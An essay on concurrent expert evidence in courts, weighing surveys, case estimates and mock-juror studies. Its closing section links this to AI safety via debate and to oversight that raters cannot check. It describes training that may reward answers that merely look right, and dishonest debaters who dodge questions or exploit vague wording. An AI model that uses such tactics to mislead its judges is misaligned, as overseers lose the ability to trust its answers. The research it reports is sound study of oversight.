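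An opposing expert can still correct mistakes, and partisanship may even help. B has a reason to search A's figures for a warehouse sale, because finding one helps B's client. B has no such reason to mention an error that favours B's own side, so the judge depends on A to find those. Several of the experts Edmond interviewed liked the procedure partly because it let them expose an opponent they considered incompetent. Edmond accepts that concurrent evidence can improve communication and understanding in court, provided that lawyers can still cross-examine vigorously. Delaney, the barrister who objected to advocates' loss of control, also accepts in the paper that Jackson discusses that the procedure can assist a judge "where there are complex scientific issues".

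Questioning opposing experts together adds only a limited deterrent to evasion, because an expert who gave evidence in the traditional way already knew that a rival might be listening and could brief the other side's lawyer. In a joint session, the rival can correct the evidence faster and without the risk that a lawyer will misunderstand the correction, which matters most when the subject is highly technical. Rares argues that experts are more precise when they know that a colleague understands exactly what they are saying, and Edmond grants that opposing experts "may exert some discipline" on each other. This may discourage deliberately vague answers, but it will not stop experts from making honest mistakes.

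The claim that testifying alongside a peer makes experts less loyal to the party that hired them has the least support. It may be true of experts who feel pressure from a client, but Edmond found little evidence for it in general, and it does not apply to experts hired for opinions they honestly hold. To detect bias in how a party selected its expert, a judge would need to know how many other experts the party consulted first and what they thought, which the experts in the joint session may not know.

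## What pilots and surveys found about narrowing disputes, time and cost

Supporters of concurrent evidence also say that it narrows disputes, shortens hearings and saves money. Tribunals, lawyers and researchers have examined these claims since the early 2000s, mainly by asking participants. Most judges and lawyers who have used the procedure think it helps the court deal with conflicting experts, but they agree less about how much hearing time it saves. In a 2016 English survey, fewer than half of the judges, lawyers and experts thought it saved the parties money.

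### Who took part in the studies

Australia's Federal Court had used joint sessions mainly for complicated disputes in big cases. Downes wanted to know whether they also helped in "run of the mill" ones, such as claims by injured workers and military veterans, so his tribunal, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ran a study in New South Wales. He described the design and gave early results in the tribunal's *A Brief History of Concurrent Evidence* (2004).

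Tribunal members chose the cases, looking for disputes that depended on expert evidence and had experts from similar disciplines, with comparable expertise, commenting on the same issues. Both parties had to have a representative. After each case, the members who heard it filled in a questionnaire, and the tribunal also asked the lawyers and experts for their views. By the end of January 2004, the tribunal had used concurrent evidence in about 30 hearings and had data on 22 finished cases. Members had returned 26 questionnaires, presumably because more than one member heard some of the cases.

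The tribunal finished the study in November 2005. By then members had considered close to 200 cases and used the procedure in almost 50, according to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal's *30 Years of Review by the AAT* (2006). All but one were workers' or veterans' claims with medical evidence. In a talk published by the tribunal (2006), Downes told barristers that the procedure was "generally effective and broadly liked, even by lawyers", but he chose not to give the statistics. His detailed figures date from 2004, when the tribunal had data on fewer than half of the final number of cases.

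Hazel Genn, a legal scholar at University College London, wrote an interim report on the Manchester pilot, which ran in three courts for two years from June 2010. The pilot could not test what happens when a judge imposes a joint session, because both parties had to agree to each one.

The Civil Justice Council carried out its own survey in 2016, partly because it considered the pilot study limited. The results appear in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and ‘Hot-Tubbing’ in English Litigation Since the ‘Jackson Reforms’* (2016). The council sent questionnaires to about 50 judges, and 14 replied (about 28%). It invited lawyers through blogs, a legal publisher, a conference and professional associations, and experts mainly through their own organisations. Replies came from 33 lawyers and 51 experts, but the response rates for these groups are unknown because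 nobody knows how many people saw the invitations. The council sought people who had used the procedure in English courts, but it also accepted replies from people who had met it in arbitration or abroad, or who only had a view on it.

De Villiers (2016), in *Accessibility to Law*, reports on experts who had appeared before the State Administrative Tribunal of Western Australia between 2005 and 2015. The tribunal invited 63 experts to give interviews and 53 accepted (84%), by far the highest response rate among these studies. However, De Villiers is a member of the tribunal and conducted interviews for the research, so experts who hoped to appear there again had a reason to answer favourably.

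As an academic, Edmond had no such power over the people he interviewed in New South Wales. He chose the comments he published because they "introduce ambivalence" missing from the judges' praise. The comments show what lawyers and experts objected to, but not how many objected.

KordaMentha (2021), an advisory firm whose partners give expert evidence, worked with the Australian Bar Association to survey judges, barristers, other lawyers and experts. Over 60% of the participants had more than 15 years' experience in their current role, but over 60% had dealt with concurrent evidence fewer than ten times. The firm's summary gives percentages without the number of people in each group, so it is unclear how many judges were behind its most striking result, that 90% of judges preferred concurrent evidence to traditional cross-examination.

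The table compares what the studies measured. "No figure" means that the published results described here do not include a number.

| Study | Narrowing | Hearing time | Cost to the parties | Settlement | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals tribunal, 2004 results | No figure | Shorter: 8 of 26 replies. Same: 17. Longer: 1 | No figure | At least 37 selected cases ended without a joint session, most by settlement | Improved: 19 of 26 replies |
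| English survey, 2016 | Comments only | Saved time: all judges who had used it, 56% of lawyers, 73% of experts | Saved money: 33% of judges, 28% of lawyers, 45% of experts | No figure | Improved: 83% of judges, 84% of lawyers, 60% of experts |
| Western Australian interviews | 96% of experts found the joint conference helpful | Savings reported, mainly from the joint conference | No figure | 32% of experts said the joint conference may help | No figure |
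| New South Wales interviews, 2007–08 | Experts doubted that they could narrow disputes much | Comments only | Several people said costs did not fall or had risen | No figure | Comments only |
| Australian survey, 2021 | No figure | Participants named efficiency as an advantage | No figure | No figure | Participants named clarity as an advantage |

### Whether disputes became narrower

The highest figure for narrowing comes from Western Australia and concerns the joint conference rather than the joint session. De Villiers reports that 96% of the experts called the conference helpful or extremely helpful for identifying agreement and reducing the issues in dispute. These are two different benefits, so an expert who learned exactly where a colleague disagreed could have called the conference extremely helpful even if the dispute was as wide as before. De Villiers similarly notes that a conference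 can clarify the reasons for a disagreement without reducing the number of disputed issues.

Some conferences did change an expert's position. One interviewee in Western Australia remembered an expert who substantially adjusted a report after the discussion without losing face. In New South Wales, the experts who spoke to Edmond doubted they could do much to reduce disagreement, either in the conference or in court, but they generally liked concurrent evidence anyway.

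Joint sessions can also produce agreement. In *Streetmap v Google*, an English competition case, Justice Roth wrote that the session led to "a significant measure of agreement" between the two economists. He added that the basic economic questions were not particularly complex, and that the economists remained very divided over how to interpret some of the data. One judge told the Civil Justice Council that experts were more likely to agree if the parties knew about the joint session beforehand, so some of the narrowing may happen before the session starts.

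Judges also praise sessions that did not narrow the dispute. In *Halverson v Dobler*, a 2006 medical negligence case, McClellan had to decide whether a doctor's failure to perform an electrocardiogram had led to a patient's catastrophic brain injury. He called the specialists' joint evidence "highly productive and efficient", although they still disagreed on critical issues. A judge's praise is therefore a poor measure of narrowing. A better measure would be the number of disputed issues in the experts' individual reports, in the joint report and at the end of the joint session. None of the published results described here includes such a count.

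The evidence on settlement is weak. At least 37 of the cases that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal selected for concurrent evidence ended without it, more than the 30 or so that had reached a joint session. Downes thought the procedure might make settlement more likely, and some members agreed. One thought that a case that settled the day before the hearing would probably have settled anyway, but a day later and at greater expense. The member also mentioned that the issues were narrow and the doctors' opinions were close, which would have made settlement easier under any procedure.

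Downes told barristers that only a small proportion of cases go to a hearing. To show that concurrent evidence increases settlement, the tribunal would need to know how often similar cases settle when nobody has proposed a joint session. The Western Australian tribunal tells experts that a joint conference is not for negotiating a settlement, but about a third of the experts there thought it could help produce one.

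### Time saved in ordinary cases

In the tribunal's early results, members most often said that concurrent evidence made no difference to the length of the hearing. They were slightly more positive about the time the experts took, which ten said was shorter, fourteen about the same and two longer. Savings ranged from an hour or less to two hours. When the study was complete, Downes said only that the procedure did not lengthen most hearings.

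These modest results make sense for a claim about one worker's injury, because if each side calls one doctor, a joint session has little repetition to remove. Edmond expects larger savings when many experts give evidence, because each can simply endorse or qualify what a colleague has said. The lawyers also don't have to introduce the same issue again for every witness.

The time saved also depends on whether the joint session replaces cross-examination or is added to it. In the English survey, 41% of lawyers said that the joint session had not saved hearing time. Five of the lawyers who said this, or who could not judge, reported that the experts had also been fully cross-examined. The tribunal found the same problem in one of its two slower cases, where the lawyers took the experts back through evidence they had already given in the joint session.

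An article in the legal journal Hearsay describes ten joint sessions, across seven jurisdictions, in which six KordaMentha partners took part. The sessions were generally shorter than the partners would have expected under traditional cross-examination. The procedure also varied a great deal. Some experts gave opening statements and others did not, and lawyers sometimes questioned experts on their individual reports even though they had written a joint one. Claims that concurrent evidence saved time may therefore refer to quite different kinds of hearing.

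### Estimates of hearings that never happened

The best-known claims about time come from individual cases. McClellan said in 2005 that a joint session could take half the time of traditional evidence, or "as little as 20%", but he named no cases in support. Other judges and tribunals have given estimates for particular hearings.

| Case | What the figures cover | Estimated time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
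| Coonawarra wine region (2001) | The whole hearing | Six months | Five weeks |
| *Uniting Church Homes* (2005) | The whole final hearing | Up to two weeks | The equivalent of one day |
| *Ironbridge* (2007) | Traffic engineers' evidence | A week or more | Less than a day |
| *Baby X* (2011) | Three experts' evidence | Two days | Four hours |
| *Streetmap v Google* (2016) | Two economists' evidence | Two days | One day |
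| *Fluor v ZPMC* (2016) | Several pairs of experts | Five days | Three days |

Judges can measure how long joint sessions took, but the size of the saving depends on their estimate of how long the same experts would have taken if cross-examined separately. In *Fluor*, the joint sessions took three days. That is a saving of 40% if sequential evidence would have taken five days, 25% if it would have taken four, and nothing if it would have taken three. The judge making the estimate has usually also chosen the procedure, and so has a reason to think it worked.

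The Coonawarra hearing is the most dramatic example and one of the hardest to interpret. A very large number of wine businesses took part, and the tribunal heard panels of experts in subjects such as grape growing, soil, maps, history and wine marketing. The hearing was expected to take six months because there were so many experts. But hearings can be shorter than estimated for other reasons, such as the parties dropping witnesses or arguments. The experts had also supplied "voluminous written statements", which may have shortened their oral evidence. The estimated and actual times both cover the whole hearing, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from hearing the experts together.

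*Uniting Church Homes*, a Western Australian case, has a similar problem, because the tribunal credited other case management methods as well as concurrent evidence. *Ironbridge*, also from Western Australia, is more convincing because the tribunal was estimating the time for only the traffic engineers' evidence. Even if sequential evidence had taken half as long as the tribunal estimated, the engineers would have needed more than two days instead of less than one. The session did not settle the engineers' dispute, however, and the tribunal noted that "significant professional disagreement remained between them".

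Even good estimates would not show what usually happens, because judges are more likely to mention the time saved when it is remarkable and rarely note that a procedure made no difference. The tribunal's study avoids this problem, because members had to answer the question about time after every case. That is probably why it shows much smaller savings than the famous examples.

### How court savings become preparation costs

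In the English survey, every judge who had used the procedure said it saved hearing time, but only a third of the judges thought it saved the parties money. The lawyers were even more doubtful that it saved money. The Civil Justice Council called the result counter-intuitive and suggested further research. No respondent explained their answer about cost, so the reasons are partly inferred.

The most likely reason is that work moves from the hearing to the preparation. The experts' joint report, the lawyers' list of issues and the judge's reading all take time. The council warned, in the report published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, that the judge's reading could take longer than the hearing time it saved. The public then pays for the judge's extra work, and other people may wait longer for their cases.

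A much shorter hearing can save the parties very little money, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a day in court costs the two sides $40,000 in total, and hearing the experts together saves two days, or $80,000. The two experts each spend an extra 20 hours on the conference and joint report, at $500 an hour, which costs $20,000. The lawyers spend an extra 100 hours preparing, at the same rate, which costs $50,000. The parties have saved $10,000. If the joint session had saved only one day, they would have lost $30,000. If the case was going to settle before the hearing anyway, the whole $70,000 is an additional expense.

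Some of Edmond's interviewees said this had happened to them. One expert thought that the court's costs seemed to have fallen while his or her clients' costs had risen "by one hundred and fifty per cent". Another said the court ought to look at "both sides of the coin". A barrister reported that neither he nor his colleagues had seen any saving in costs. These are individual complaints, made soon after several reforms were introduced together, and Edmond did not compare bills from different cases. But they are consistent with the English survey and come from people who know what clients pay.

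Edmond also points out that the judges who introduced the reforms are among their main beneficiaries. Shorter hearings ease the court's workload, and a clear joint report makes the judgment easier to write. In the tribunal's study, 17 of the 26 respondents said that concurrent evidence had made the decision easier to write and deliver, and 11 said it had made this faster. Courts should not assume that the parties share these savings.

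### What judges see and what experts experience

Participants were most positive about how useful the evidence was. In the tribunal's early results, 24 of the 26 respondents said concurrent evidence made it easier to compare the experts, and 24 said it improved the decision-making process. All 26 said it let the experts comment on the facts as they had emerged at the hearing, instead of relying on notes made in their consulting rooms months before. In the English survey, 94% of lawyers and 71% of experts thought it helped the court decide disputed issues.

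The percentages for English judges are less precise than they look because they come from very few people. No whole number of judges out of 14 gives 83% or 33%, so some of the 14 can't have answered those questions. One judge more or fewer would change either figure by at least seven percentage points.

Tribunal members were more likely than experts to say that concurrent evidence reduced bias. In 21 of 26 replies, tribunal members said it had made the experts more objective. When the Civil Justice Council asked experts whether they and their colleagues gave evidence more neutrally, 44% said yes and 42% said no. The two groups were in different countries and answered different questions. Still, experts know better than judges what they would have said in an ordinary hearing, and they were almost evenly divided.

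Experts also had more complaints. Of those who replied in England, 39% had learned that they would give evidence together only after the last hearing before the trial, and 35% had learned on the day. One, who had five minutes' warning, found it nerve-racking at first but positive overall. Another described a session in which the claimant's only expert had to answer before two experts for the defendants and could respond to them only after interrupting to ask the judge's permission. In the 2021 Australian survey, half of the judges had seen "much improvement" in concurrent evidence over the previous five years, compared with 8% of the experts.

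People also gave different accounts of simple facts. In the English survey, 75% of lawyers said that the judge had alternated which expert answered first, but only 39% of experts said so. The two groups may have been describing different hearings. If the hearings were the same, some people had forgotten the order or never noticed it, and their answers to harder questions, such as how much time the session saved, may also be unreliable.

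### What a fairer comparison would need

Courts used the procedure mostly where they expected it to work. By early 2004, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected 45 cases as unsuitable, and the tribunal had recorded reasons for 32 of them. The most common reason, given in ten cases, was that the experts had different levels of expertise. In six cases, members thought concurrent evidence would cost too much, and in five that it would make the hearing longer. This screening was sensible, but it excluded some of the cases most likely to show higher costs or longer hearings. The results therefore apply to cases that a judge has already found suitable, and are weak evidence of what would happen if the procedure were compulsory.

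Downes said in 2006 that his tribunal was the only body that had "scientifically evaluated" concurrent evidence. The tribunal set its criteria and designed its questionnaires carefully, but the plan he described in 2004 included no comparison group of similar cases in which the experts gave evidence separately. The rejected cases could not serve as that group because members had rejected them for being different.

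Most of the Australian results also mix the effects of the joint report with those of the joint session. If experts settle half of their disagreements in a conference and then give evidence together, the hearing will be shorter than one with neither step, but it might have been just as short if they had given evidence separately after the conference. One senior lawyer told De Villiers that conferences alone often cut hearing time by half or more.

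The English results are more helpful here because English experts normally meet and write a joint statement before trial, whether they will testify together or separately. In ordinary trials, they also usually testify one after the other, without weeks of other witnesses in between. Any difference an English judge sees between a joint session and an ordinary trial is therefore more likely to come from the session itself. Estimates such as the two days cut to one in *Streetmap* are still guesses, but they are more likely to reflect the effect of the joint session.

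A court could measure these effects better by choosing suitable cases, waiting for the joint reports, and then deciding at random which experts would give evidence together. It would record the length of each hearing, the judge's reading time and the parties' bills, and include cases that settled after the random choice. With enough cases, the two groups would differ only by chance and in the procedure used, so nobody would have to estimate how long a hearing would have taken under the other method. Judges can already choose either method, so neither group would receive an untried procedure. This experiment would measure time, cost and settlement, but testing whether judges reached the right answer would require a different method.

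Until a court runs such a trial, the best support for concurrent evidence comes from lawyers, who had reason to be critical. Edmond found that lawyers tended to dislike the procedure, yet nearly all the lawyers in the English survey said it helped the court resolve disagreements between experts. Lawyers who liked the procedure may have been more likely to reply, but those who did reply were not simply enthusiasts, since only 28% thought it saved their clients money. Their answers support using a joint session to help a judge understand a suitable case, and probably to shorten the evidence when there are many experts or when the session replaces most of the cross-examination. There is much less evidence that joint sessions reduce the parties' costs.

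## Whether the judge can tell which expert is right

A joint session might make the evidence clearer, make the judge more confident, or help the judge decide correctly. The first two can happen without the third, because a judge can follow a clear explanation without knowing that it leaves out an important study.

### Clarity, confidence and correctness

Most of the claims for concurrent evidence concern clarity and confidence. In a paper for the Federal Court of Australia, Rares says the procedure makes the experts, lawyers and judge less likely to misunderstand what the experts are saying. McClellan (2008) goes further in *Two Contemporary Challenges*, saying that watching experts talk to each other greatly improves a judge's ability to decide which one to accept. But McClellan and the tribunal members who said that joint sessions had improved their decisions could observe only how easily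 they chose between experts and how sure they felt.

Courts can rarely check whether a judge chose the right expert. If two doctors disagree about whether an earlier test would have prevented a brain injury, nobody can go back and do the test. The losing party can appeal, but appeal judges usually work from the same evidence. McClellan notes that because judges publish their reasons, members of the expert's profession can also see what science the judge applied and point out mistakes. This is more likely to expose an error about medicine in general than one about a particular patient.

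Occasionally an inquiry uncovers the truth years later. Justice Pepper of the Land and Environment Court of NSW describes the case of Charles Smith, an Ontario pathologist with a high reputation for investigating children's deaths. A 2008 inquiry found that he had seen his role as helping the prosecution to "make a case look good", and his evidence had led to several wrongful convictions for murder. Such discoveries are too rare to show which way of hearing experts produces more correct decisions. Experiments on AI debate avoid this problem by using questions whose answers the researchers already know.

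### Davies's objection

Geoffrey Davies, the former Queensland judge, thought that joint sessions could make judges less accurate, although he also wanted to change the traditional method. He had argued for experts appointed by the court, and Downes, in a talk published by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, named him as a leading advocate of change.

Davies, whose objection Pepper quotes, expected the joint session to turn expert witnesses into "expert advocates". He feared a stalemate between two convincing opinions, but thought it more likely that the judge would be "unwittingly convinced by the more articulate and apparently authoritative personality". A barrister told Edmond of a similar fear, that "the force of the personality rather than the logic of the evidence" would win.

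The argument has four steps:

1. Experts who have to answer and challenge a rival in public start to argue a case.
2. The judge lacks the training to check whose reasoning is sound.
3. The judge therefore relies on how the experts come across, and prefers the more articulate one.
4. The more complex the subject, the less the judge can check, so the more the experts' manner matters.

Davies also has to assume that articulate experts are no more likely to be right than others, and that a joint session gives them a bigger advantage than another procedure would. The second assumption is open to doubt, because articulate experts do well in traditional trials too.

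### Whether experts become advocates

In an experiment that bears on the first step, Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) asked clinicians and advanced doctoral students to assess whether a defendant was criminally responsible for his actions. The researchers identified which participants already leaned towards the prosecution or the defence, then randomly assigned the participants to testify in the traditional way, to write a joint report and testify concurrently, or to act as court-appointed experts. Ninety-three people gave an initial opinion, 52 finished a report and 48 testified.

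Prosecution experts rated the defendant much more responsible than defence experts did. The gap was 1.87 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. It did not shrink as the concurrent experts wrote their joint report and testified. Their reports were no different from the traditional experts' reports, and their testimony differed only slightly.

The result counts against Heerey's belief that sitting beside a colleague reduces partisanship. It also counts against Davies, because the joint session didn't make the experts noticeably more like advocates. With only 48 people testifying, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

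A report in the research database Grantome describes a project of three experiments, the first of which appears to be this one. According to the report, the court-appointed experts' earlier leanings did not affect their ratings, which supports Davies's preference for such experts.

In another of the project's experiments, lawyers read the résumés of six experts who varied in expertise and bias. The lawyers rated the most biased experts as the most desirable, but 56% chose to hire a highly credible expert with little bias. Their choices were the same whether they were preparing for a traditional trial or a concurrent one. Edmond had predicted that lawyers would hire differently once they lost control of the experts' meeting. The results don't support that prediction, although lawyers may choose more cautiously in an experiment than when a client's money is at stake.

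### The replies of Menon and McClellan

Pepper quotes Chief Justice Menon, who replied to the worry that the format favours assertive experts by saying that this "alleged drawback seems to pale in comparison to its virtues". His answer is reasonable if the advantage is small. But a shorter and clearer hearing doesn't make up for a judge picking the wrong expert because the right one spoke badly.

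People often asked McClellan whether concurrent evidence favoured the more talkative witness, and he said that in his experience "the opposite is true". An expert who has to answer a colleague has less chance to distract attention from a weak answer. Many experts treat cross-examination as a contest they must win, and a shy expert performs far better without that pressure. He thought a skilful lawyer was much more likely than a professional colleague to overwhelm a shy expert. A judge can also step in to give someone a proper chance to speak, though McClellan had rarely needed to.

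This argument is persuasive as a comparison with traditional cross-examination. Norman Birkett's question about brass destroyed an engineer's credibility partly because no colleague was there to say the question was defective. But the argument doesn't answer someone who wants court-appointed experts, who don't have to appear more convincing than an opponent.

McClellan's experience is also poor evidence on Davies's main point. Davies said that the judge would be convinced *unwittingly*, and a judge won over by an expert's confident manner will usually believe that the expert's reasoning was better. McClellan could see that shy experts spoke more freely, but he could not see whether he had given their opinions the right weight. Edmond notes that McClellan was also unusually experienced with the procedure and enthusiastic about it, so other judges may manage it less well.

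### How the judge chose in *Halverson v Dobler*

McClellan's reasons in *Halverson v Dobler*, the 2006 negligence case, show what a judge may rely on. The patient had lost consciousness several times before his heart stopped, but his family doctor had not sent him to a cardiologist or for an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity.

In his 2008 talk, McClellan described a trial that closely matches this one, though he did not name it. Five general practitioners gave evidence together for a day and a half, and McClellan thought they would have taken at least five days separately. Four cardiologists then gave evidence together in one day. They narrowed their dispute to a single question, on which they still disagreed. McClellan called that day the most significant he had spent in court in more than 35 years as a lawyer.

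Three GPs gave evidence for the defendant, according to Mondaq's *What constitutes negligent medical practice*, but McClellan found against him, so McClellan evidently did not just count the experts on each side. In comments that Edmond quotes, McClellan said he found Dr Mackey's evidence the most helpful, and that Dr Bunker impressed him by making "reasonable and appropriate concessions" that qualified his main position. Drs Ford and Walsh had not always made such concessions.

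Edmond objects that a willingness to concede, a clear opinion and a quick, credible reply may help a judge choose between experts, but do not show whether an opinion is reliable. The judge cannot learn from them whether the expert's assumptions are true or whether the medical literature supports the conclusion.

McClellan had other reasons too. According to Mondaq's *Medical negligence*, he found that the defendant's experts had made inappropriate assumptions about the facts and considered important events in the patient's history in isolation. They had also overlooked that the doctor saw the patient four times in February 2001 at a hospital where he could easily have obtained an ECG. The Court of Appeal reviewed the evidence and upheld the decision.

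A judge needs no medical training to notice that an expert has overlooked where a consultation took place. Davies's second step is too sweeping, because judges can check an expert's factual assumptions, arithmetic and consistency for themselves. They are less able to judge disputes about the science, such as the one among the cardiologists. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* cites research showing that advanced law students were much worse than psychology graduate students at evaluating statistics and research methods. The legal scholar Valerie Hans lists the same subjects, along with estimates of probability, among those that jurors find hardest.

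A good opposing expert can sometimes turn a scientific question into one the judge can check. In the invented valuation dispute, the judge didn't need to know how to value a business to see that the company could sell its warehouse only once. A joint session is most likely to improve accuracy when the error, like this one, is hard to find but easy to recognise once someone points it out. It helps less when the judge would need years of training to understand the correction.

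### When a concession is a good sign

A concession is evidence that an expert is right if experts who are right concede more often than experts who are wrong. Suppose a judge initially thinks an expert is equally likely to be right or wrong. Suppose also that, when challenged on a doubtful point, experts who are right concede it 60% of the time and experts who are wrong concede it 20% of the time. Out of 100 experts of each kind, 80 will concede, and 60 of those 80 will be right. A concession therefore raises the judge's estimate that the expert is right from 50% to 75%.

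Now suppose experts learn that judges admire concessions, and the experts who are wrong start conceding 50% of the time. Of the 110 who concede, 60 are right, so a concession raises the estimated chance that an expert is right only to about 55%. The experts' behaviour looks the same to the judge, who may feel just as confident as before.

Experts can most easily fake reasonableness by conceding points that don't matter. An expert who accepts that a colleague's figure is out by 1% appears open-minded and loses nothing. Conceding something that weakens the client's case is better evidence of honesty, because the expert has more to lose. By McClellan's account, Dr Bunker's concessions were of this kind. A concession is also more convincing if the expert explains what changed their mind and the judge can check the explanation.

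A refusal to concede is even harder to interpret. Drs Ford and Walsh may have been stubborn, or they may have been right on some of the points they would not concede. A judge who always rewards concessions will penalise experts who have no mistakes to admit.

Other cues have similar weaknesses. An expert who answers quickly may know the subject well or may have testified about it many times. Relevant experience makes a good opinion more likely on average, but it often does little to help the judge choose between two experts who both have it.

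### What swayed mock jurors

Researchers have compared concurrent with sequential evidence in experiments with mock jurors, people who watch or read about a trial and decide it as a jury would. In the second experiment of the project described on Grantome, members of the public eligible for jury service watched an hour-long re-enactment of a robbery trial in which the defendant claimed to have been insane. The researchers varied whether the experts testified concurrently or traditionally, whether they used jargon, which side's expert had better credentials, and how strong the evidence of insanity was.

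When the experts testified in the traditional way, jurors tended to agree with the one who had better credentials, regardless of the strength of the evidence, but credentials made no difference when the experts testified concurrently. This fits Pepper's argument that a joint session shifts attention from experts' credentials to their reasoning, and it counts against Davies. Jurors responded to the strength of the evidence overall. According to the report, the concurrent format did not interfere with this, but the report includes no finding that it made jurors any better at it.

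Credentials also differ from eloquence, because an expert lists qualifications once, at the start, but can be fluent throughout the session. The jurors watched a re-enactment, so neither expert could dominate the discussion unless the script allowed it.

Krauss, Gongola and colleagues (2018), in *Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub*, tested 150 people from a jury pool, also with an insanity case. Hearing the experts concurrently made those who favoured the defence seem more credible, but it did not improve jurors' understanding of the testimony or change their verdicts. Jurors' existing attitudes to the insanity defence affected both. The study illustrates why it matters to measure credibility, understanding and verdicts separately.

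Both experiments used insanity cases and jurors, but Australian courts mostly use the procedure in civil cases that a judge decides alone. Judges have more practice at discounting an expert's confident manner, and they can ask questions. They may still struggle with technical evidence for the same reasons jurors do.

An older experiment supports Davies's claim about complexity. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists disagreed about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs could have caused the plaintiff's illness. The researchers varied how complex the testimony was and how strong an expert's credentials were. Strong credentials made the expert more persuasive when the testimony was complex, but had little effect when it was simple. Each of the four groups had only about 14 people, and the scientists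 did not give evidence concurrently. If the result holds, the concurrent format might be most useful in complex cases, because it seems to weaken the influence of credentials.

Jurors may also notice that an expert is poorly informed but not let this affect their decision. In *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015), researchers varied how much a forensic expert appeared to know. The expert's apparent knowledge had a statistically significant effect on mock jurors but was of little practical use in predicting their decisions.

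### Better judgment or more scepticism

If an opposing expert's criticism leads jurors to reject a flawed study, it may have taught them to recognise the flaw, or it may have made them distrust experts in general. To tell the difference, researchers also have to test jurors with a sound study. Suppose that without criticism, jurors reject both flawed and sound studies 30% of the time. If criticism raises both figures to 60%, jurors have become more sceptical but no better at telling the studies apart. If it raises only the figure for flawed studies, they have become better at telling them apart.

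In 2008, Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors notice flawed research. They gave mock jurors a written trial transcript and varied the quality of the research that the defence's expert relied on. Some jurors read no reply from a prosecution expert, some read a standard reply, and some read a reply that addressed the research methods. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony but no better at noticing flaws. Jurors who read a reply convicted more often, regardless of whether the defence's research was sound or the reply addressed its methods.

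This casts serious doubt on the assumption that a qualified critic is enough to expose a weak analysis. But Levett and Kovera's experts testified separately, on paper, so the first could not admit the error or fail to answer the criticism in front of the jury. In a joint session, the judge can see how the first expert responds. More encouragingly, Jacqueline Austin and Kovera found in 2015 that cross-examination could teach mock jurors to notice that a study lacked a control group, without which nobody can tell whether the treatment caused the result. Cross-examination might therefore help sharpen an expert's criticism, which is a reason to keep it in a joint session.

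### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would use invented cases where the researchers know the right answer. An independent specialist would write each case and usually plant an error in one expert's report. Some errors would be easy to recognise once pointed out, such as counting the warehouse sale every year. Some would conflict with a document in the case file, and others would need real expertise to understand, such as an unsuitable statistical method. Some cases would contain no errors, to show how often judges reject sound evidence. A few would contain the same error in both reports, since the experts are unlikely to correct a mistake they share.

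Real experts would then testify live, without a script, so that they could miss the error or explain it badly. Each pair would testify concurrently in some cases and sequentially in others, so that neither format benefited from better witnesses. The format for each case would be chosen at random, and lawyers would cross-examine in both. The experts would write a joint report in every case, and the researchers would record whether the error came to light in the report, in the experts' discussion or in cross-examination.

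To test Davies's objection, the researchers would first have other people rate how articulately each expert spoke on an unrelated subject. They would then choose at random which expert received the faulty report, so that the more articulate one was wrong about half the time. The cases would also vary in complexity.

After each hearing, the judge would give a verdict and identify any errors in the evidence, then rate how clear the evidence was and how confident they felt. The researchers would score the verdicts and the identified errors against the known answers, and could then see whether more confident judges were right more often.

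The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose judges reach the right verdict 60% of the time with sequential evidence and 75% with concurrent evidence. Researchers would need about 150 independent decisions in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Several judges could watch the same hearing and decide separately, but their decisions would not be fully independent, because they would have seen the same experts on the same day. Testing the effect of complexity as well would require many more decisions.

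If Davies is right, judges will make more mistakes when the more articulate expert has the faulty report, and the increase will be larger in joint sessions than when the same experts testify separately. It will also grow as cases become more complex. If McClellan is right, the increase will be smaller in joint sessions.

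## How AI debaters question each other

People who train AI systems can face the same difficulty as a judge choosing between experts. Developers often train a system by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, which works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a system that writes a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. Raters who don't understand the science can't tell whether the report is correct, so training may reward whatever looks right to them.

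### Two systems rewarded for winning

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI system look for the first one's mistakes. In the simplest version, two systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The systems improve by playing against each other, as programs have done in chess and Go. After training, a system can answer questions without holding a debate.

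The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this is true in a particular setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to hear every possible argument, because if both debaters are skilled, each reply is the best one available, and a single line of argument is evidence of how the others would have turned out.

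Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate developed from attempts to break complex questions into smaller ones that a model could answer honestly. Language models were too weak to debate in words at the time, so the first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The debaters revealed a few pixels to the judge, a simple image-recognition program. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them, whereas a debater using words has many more ways to mislead.

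### Questioning an earlier copy

In late 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tried the game with people as debaters. They used physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free discussion did not work reliably even when capable judges spent about an hour on it, because the dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions, pretend not to understand them or change the subject.

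The researchers then made the debaters break their arguments into separate claims and focus on one disputed claim at a time. Dishonest debaters responded by exploiting vague wording.

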